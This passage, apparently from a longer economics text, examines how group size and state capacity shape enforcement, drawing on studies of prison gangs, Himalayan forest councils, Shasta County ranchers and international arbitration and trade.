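The quality of official enforcement matters as well as population. Scandinavian prisons have about one staff member per prisoner, and prisoners have little need to govern themselves. In one Norwegian prison, men shared smuggled medicine instead of selling it, so no one ran up debts. They lived in units of 20 to 30 and many already knew one another, so they could easily see who failed to share. Some Soviet labour camps were large but had no prison gangs. Skarbek attributes this to the guards' oppressive control, which left prisoners no room to organise.

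San Pedro is harder to explain by size. It holds fewer people than the largest English prison, and its eight housing sections average fewer than 200 each. Yet the sections elect representatives, settle disputes, punish offenders and keep registers of who owns each cell. A buyer pays the section a fee of 20 to 25 per cent of the cell's price, which helps cover maintenance and administration.

Skarbek attributes this to guards who do little except prevent escapes, and to prisoners' ownership of their cells, which gain value under good government. The explanation is plausible, but it means that quite small groups may set up central bodies when they have repairs to organise and property to protect. The population at which prisoners turn to central enforcement therefore depends on what they need it for.

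Skarbek chose a few cases that cover a wide range of conditions. In several, prison size varies along with another factor. Scandinavian prisons are small and well staffed, and California's prisons became more diverse as they grew. The cases are good evidence of how gangs replace individual reputations, but we cannot use them to work out how large a prison population must be before this happens.

A budget can understate the cost of a large institution such as a prison. Officials usually regard large prisons as cheaper per prisoner because they spread fixed costs over more people. Skarbek argues that this calculation leaves out the harm that gangs do, including more reoffending and more gang power on the streets. If planners counted this harm as a cost, the cheapest size for a prison would be smaller.

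### Paying for forest guards

Villages in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalayas, face the problem of sharing a fixed cost on a much smaller scale. Elected forest councils manage woodland that villagers use for firewood and fodder. Anyone can gain by taking more than their share, so councils may hire guards and pay them with contributions from the households that use the forest.

Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, studied a small sample of these councils and found that medium-sized groups were more likely than small or large ones to provide this kind of monitoring. Small groups struggle because a guard is a lumpy expense: hiring one for only a few weeks leaves the forest unprotected for the rest of the year. Large groups can afford a guard more easily, but they have more trouble getting everyone to contribute and keeping out those who do not.

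An invented example shows how these two difficulties can favour the middle. Suppose a guard costs 60 per period and each household gains 2 if the forest is protected. Collecting contributions and excluding non-payers costs each household 0.01 for every household in the village, because it is harder to keep track of people in a larger group. With n households, the cost for each is

60/n + 0.01n.

| Households | Share of the guard's pay | Cost of collection and exclusion | Total per household |
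|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 |
| 40 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

A guard is worth hiring in villages of 37 to 163 households. The cost per household falls and then rises as the village grows, as it did for a single monitor in Dixit's circle of traders. Here it rises because raising money and keeping people out become harder, whereas in Dixit's model it rises because of distance from the monitor.

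The upper limit is less firm than the lower one. A large village could split into smaller groups or find a cheaper way to collect contributions, and a government that can tax could do the same for a whole district. A small village has fewer options unless it can share a guard with its neighbours. The Kumaon result therefore shows that a growing group can lose its advantage if it has to rely on the same methods of collection, but it does not imply that enforcement must become too expensive in large societies.

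### Neighbours in Shasta County

A large society can have a legal system that most people hardly use. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied how landowners in rural Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto a neighbour's land. He conducted most of his interviews in 1982.

The county suited the study because its law varied from place to place. In "open range", a cattle owner was not liable for damage if the animals strayed by accident onto unfenced land. In "closed range", the owner was liable even if they had not been careless. Since 1945, the county's governing board had been able to close the range in particular areas, and had done so dozens of times. If law governed these disputes, ranchers should have behaved differently after a closure, for instance by building better fences.

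The economist Ronald Coase used a rancher and a farmer to explain why such a change might have no effect. If the two can bargain at no cost, they will agree on whatever arrangement is most valuable to them both, and the law will determine only who pays whom. Ellickson found that changes in the law indeed made no difference to things like the quality of fences, but because costs were high rather than absent. Learning the law and going to court were so expensive, compared with the damage done by a stray cow, that neighbours ignored the law and followed their own norms.

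Those norms were easy to enforce because neighbours dealt with one another in many ways over many years. They put up with minor damage and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. If someone persistently broke the norms, the others took action against that person themselves.

The United States had more than 200 million people at the time, but a rancher's dispute was with a neighbouring family. These neighbours meet far more often than once in 38 periods, the minimum for bilateral enforcement in the running example. So as a society grows, informal enforcement weakens in dealings that people move from neighbours to strangers, but it need not weaken within small communities.

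Shasta County also shows why people may not go to court even when enforcement costs little per capita. Suppose a country of millions pays 0.3 per person for its legal system, but a rancher must spend 20 to learn the law and pursue a claim. Population growth lowers the 0.3 by spreading the legal system's cost over more people, but the rancher must still spend 20, so he will not sue over damage worth 5.

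These disputes were also small, and the neighbours could rely on a state for other things, such as protecting their titles to land. Some residents evidently cared what the law on stray cattle was, since they campaigned over two proposed closures, only one of which succeeded. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book on the county, notes that he accepts in places that law affects informal order. The study is therefore strong evidence that neighbours can settle everyday disputes without law, but weaker evidence of how they would manage with no law to fall back on.

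### International trade and enforceable arbitration

International trade is a harder case for informal enforcement because the parties may live thousands of miles apart. Leeson, who argues that anarchy can be efficient, stressed that this trade has nevertheless grown enormously without a world court for private contracts. About 90 per cent of international commercial contracts provide for private arbitration, although an arbitrator who orders a trader to pay cannot seize the trader's property.

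The New York Convention of 1958 gave arbitrators' decisions the backing of governments. If an Argentinian exporter sends poor leather to a Bulgarian buyer and refuses to pay the compensation an arbitrator awards, the buyer can ask an Argentinian court to enforce the award. *How Important is State Enforcement for Trade?* (Leeson 2008) estimates how much this backing adds to trade, using the fact that countries joined at different times.

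He used about 175,000 observations of trade between pairs of 157 countries from 1950 to 1999, during which membership grew from zero to 109 countries. His gravity model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. He also accounted for factors such as shared languages, borders, currencies and colonial history, lasting differences between countries, and events that affected all countries in a given year.

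In his main estimate, two countries trade 38 per cent more if both belong to the convention and 15 per cent more if only one does. The 38 per cent increase is about as large as the effect of sharing a language. Belonging to the same regional trade agreement increases trade by 164 per cent, and sharing a currency nearly triples it.

An increase of 38 per cent means that 100 of every 138 units of trade between two members would have taken place without the treaty. That supports Leeson's view that large-scale exchange can take place with little state enforcement of this kind. Even the treaty depends partly on informal enforcement, since no higher authority can force a government to keep its promise to enforce awards.

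The estimate is fragile, however. When Leeson allowed each country's general level of trade to change from decade to decade, the estimated effect of joint membership fell to about −23 per cent. He suggests that countries may have joined because their trade was doing badly, and finds some evidence for this. If so, both estimates could understate the convention's benefit, but he could not find a suitable way to correct the problem. The effect was also close to zero before 1970, when the convention had fewer members.

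Merchants in countries that had not joined the convention still had police, ports and domestic courts. Leeson's figures therefore measure what one additional form of state enforcement contributed to trade between people who already lived under governments, not how much people would trade without a state.

Espinoza-Bardales and Morales-Arilla (2025), in *Proximity as a Substitute of Contract Enforcement in Specialized Trade*, give a reason why national courts should still matter. Traders can choose to have disputes decided under foreign law, by a foreign court or by an arbitrator. But if the loser ignores the decision, only officials in a place where the loser has assets can compel payment, and for an exporter that is usually the home country. Leeson himself accepts that the threat of forced payment may explain why most losers comply voluntarily.

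### Nearby partners and distant courts

The quality of the courts in the supplier's country should matter most when a buyer needs something made to order. If a factory orders a part to fit its own machines and receives one that does not fit, it may be unable to use the part or sell it to anyone else. The buyer can rely on those courts or send people to inspect the work before paying. Inspection costs less when the supplier is nearby, so Espinoza-Bardales and Morales-Arilla predict that good courts will matter less for trade between neighbouring countries.

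They tested this on trade between countries in 2015. They compared specialised parts and materials, which made up about 28 per cent of world trade by value, with other goods. They measured the quality of each exporter's courts with a rule-of-law index. Countries with better courts exported more of the specialised goods to trading partners at average distances. Among the closest 10 per cent of country pairs, the quality of the exporter's courts had no statistically significant effect.

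Their estimates also show that the effect of distance on trade depends on the quality of the exporter's courts. Relative to trade in other goods, doubling the distance to the buyer reduces specialised trade by about 21 per cent for an exporter at the bottom of the index and increases it by about 24 per cent for one at the top. Mexico, for example, has weak courts but exports many specialised goods, mainly to the neighbouring United States.

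Data on business travel are consistent with the explanation. When the distance to a destination doubles, corporate credit card spending there falls by about 62 per cent if the destination has the weakest courts and by about 40 per cent if it has the strongest. Business travellers seem to visit countries with weak courts mainly when the journey is short. The data do not include people's reasons for travelling, so they cannot show that the visitors were checking on suppliers.

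The result for trade held in 2012, 2018, 2021 and 2023 as well as in 2015, so video calls do not seem to have replaced visits after the pandemic. It also held when Espinoza-Bardales and Morales-Arilla replaced the index with the historical origins of each country's legal system, which today's trade cannot have influenced. But nearby countries may have other advantages in specialised trade, such as factories that already belong to the same supply chain. If those advantages help exporters in countries with weak courts most, the estimated effect of proximity would be too large.

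These findings may help explain why Leeson's average effect is modest. His data combine all kinds of goods, and traders have cheaper safeguards for many of them. For instance, an exporter who fears not being paid can ask for payment in advance or a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay once the seller presents the agreed documents. A buyer of custom-made parts has fewer options, and fewer still if the supplier is on another continent.
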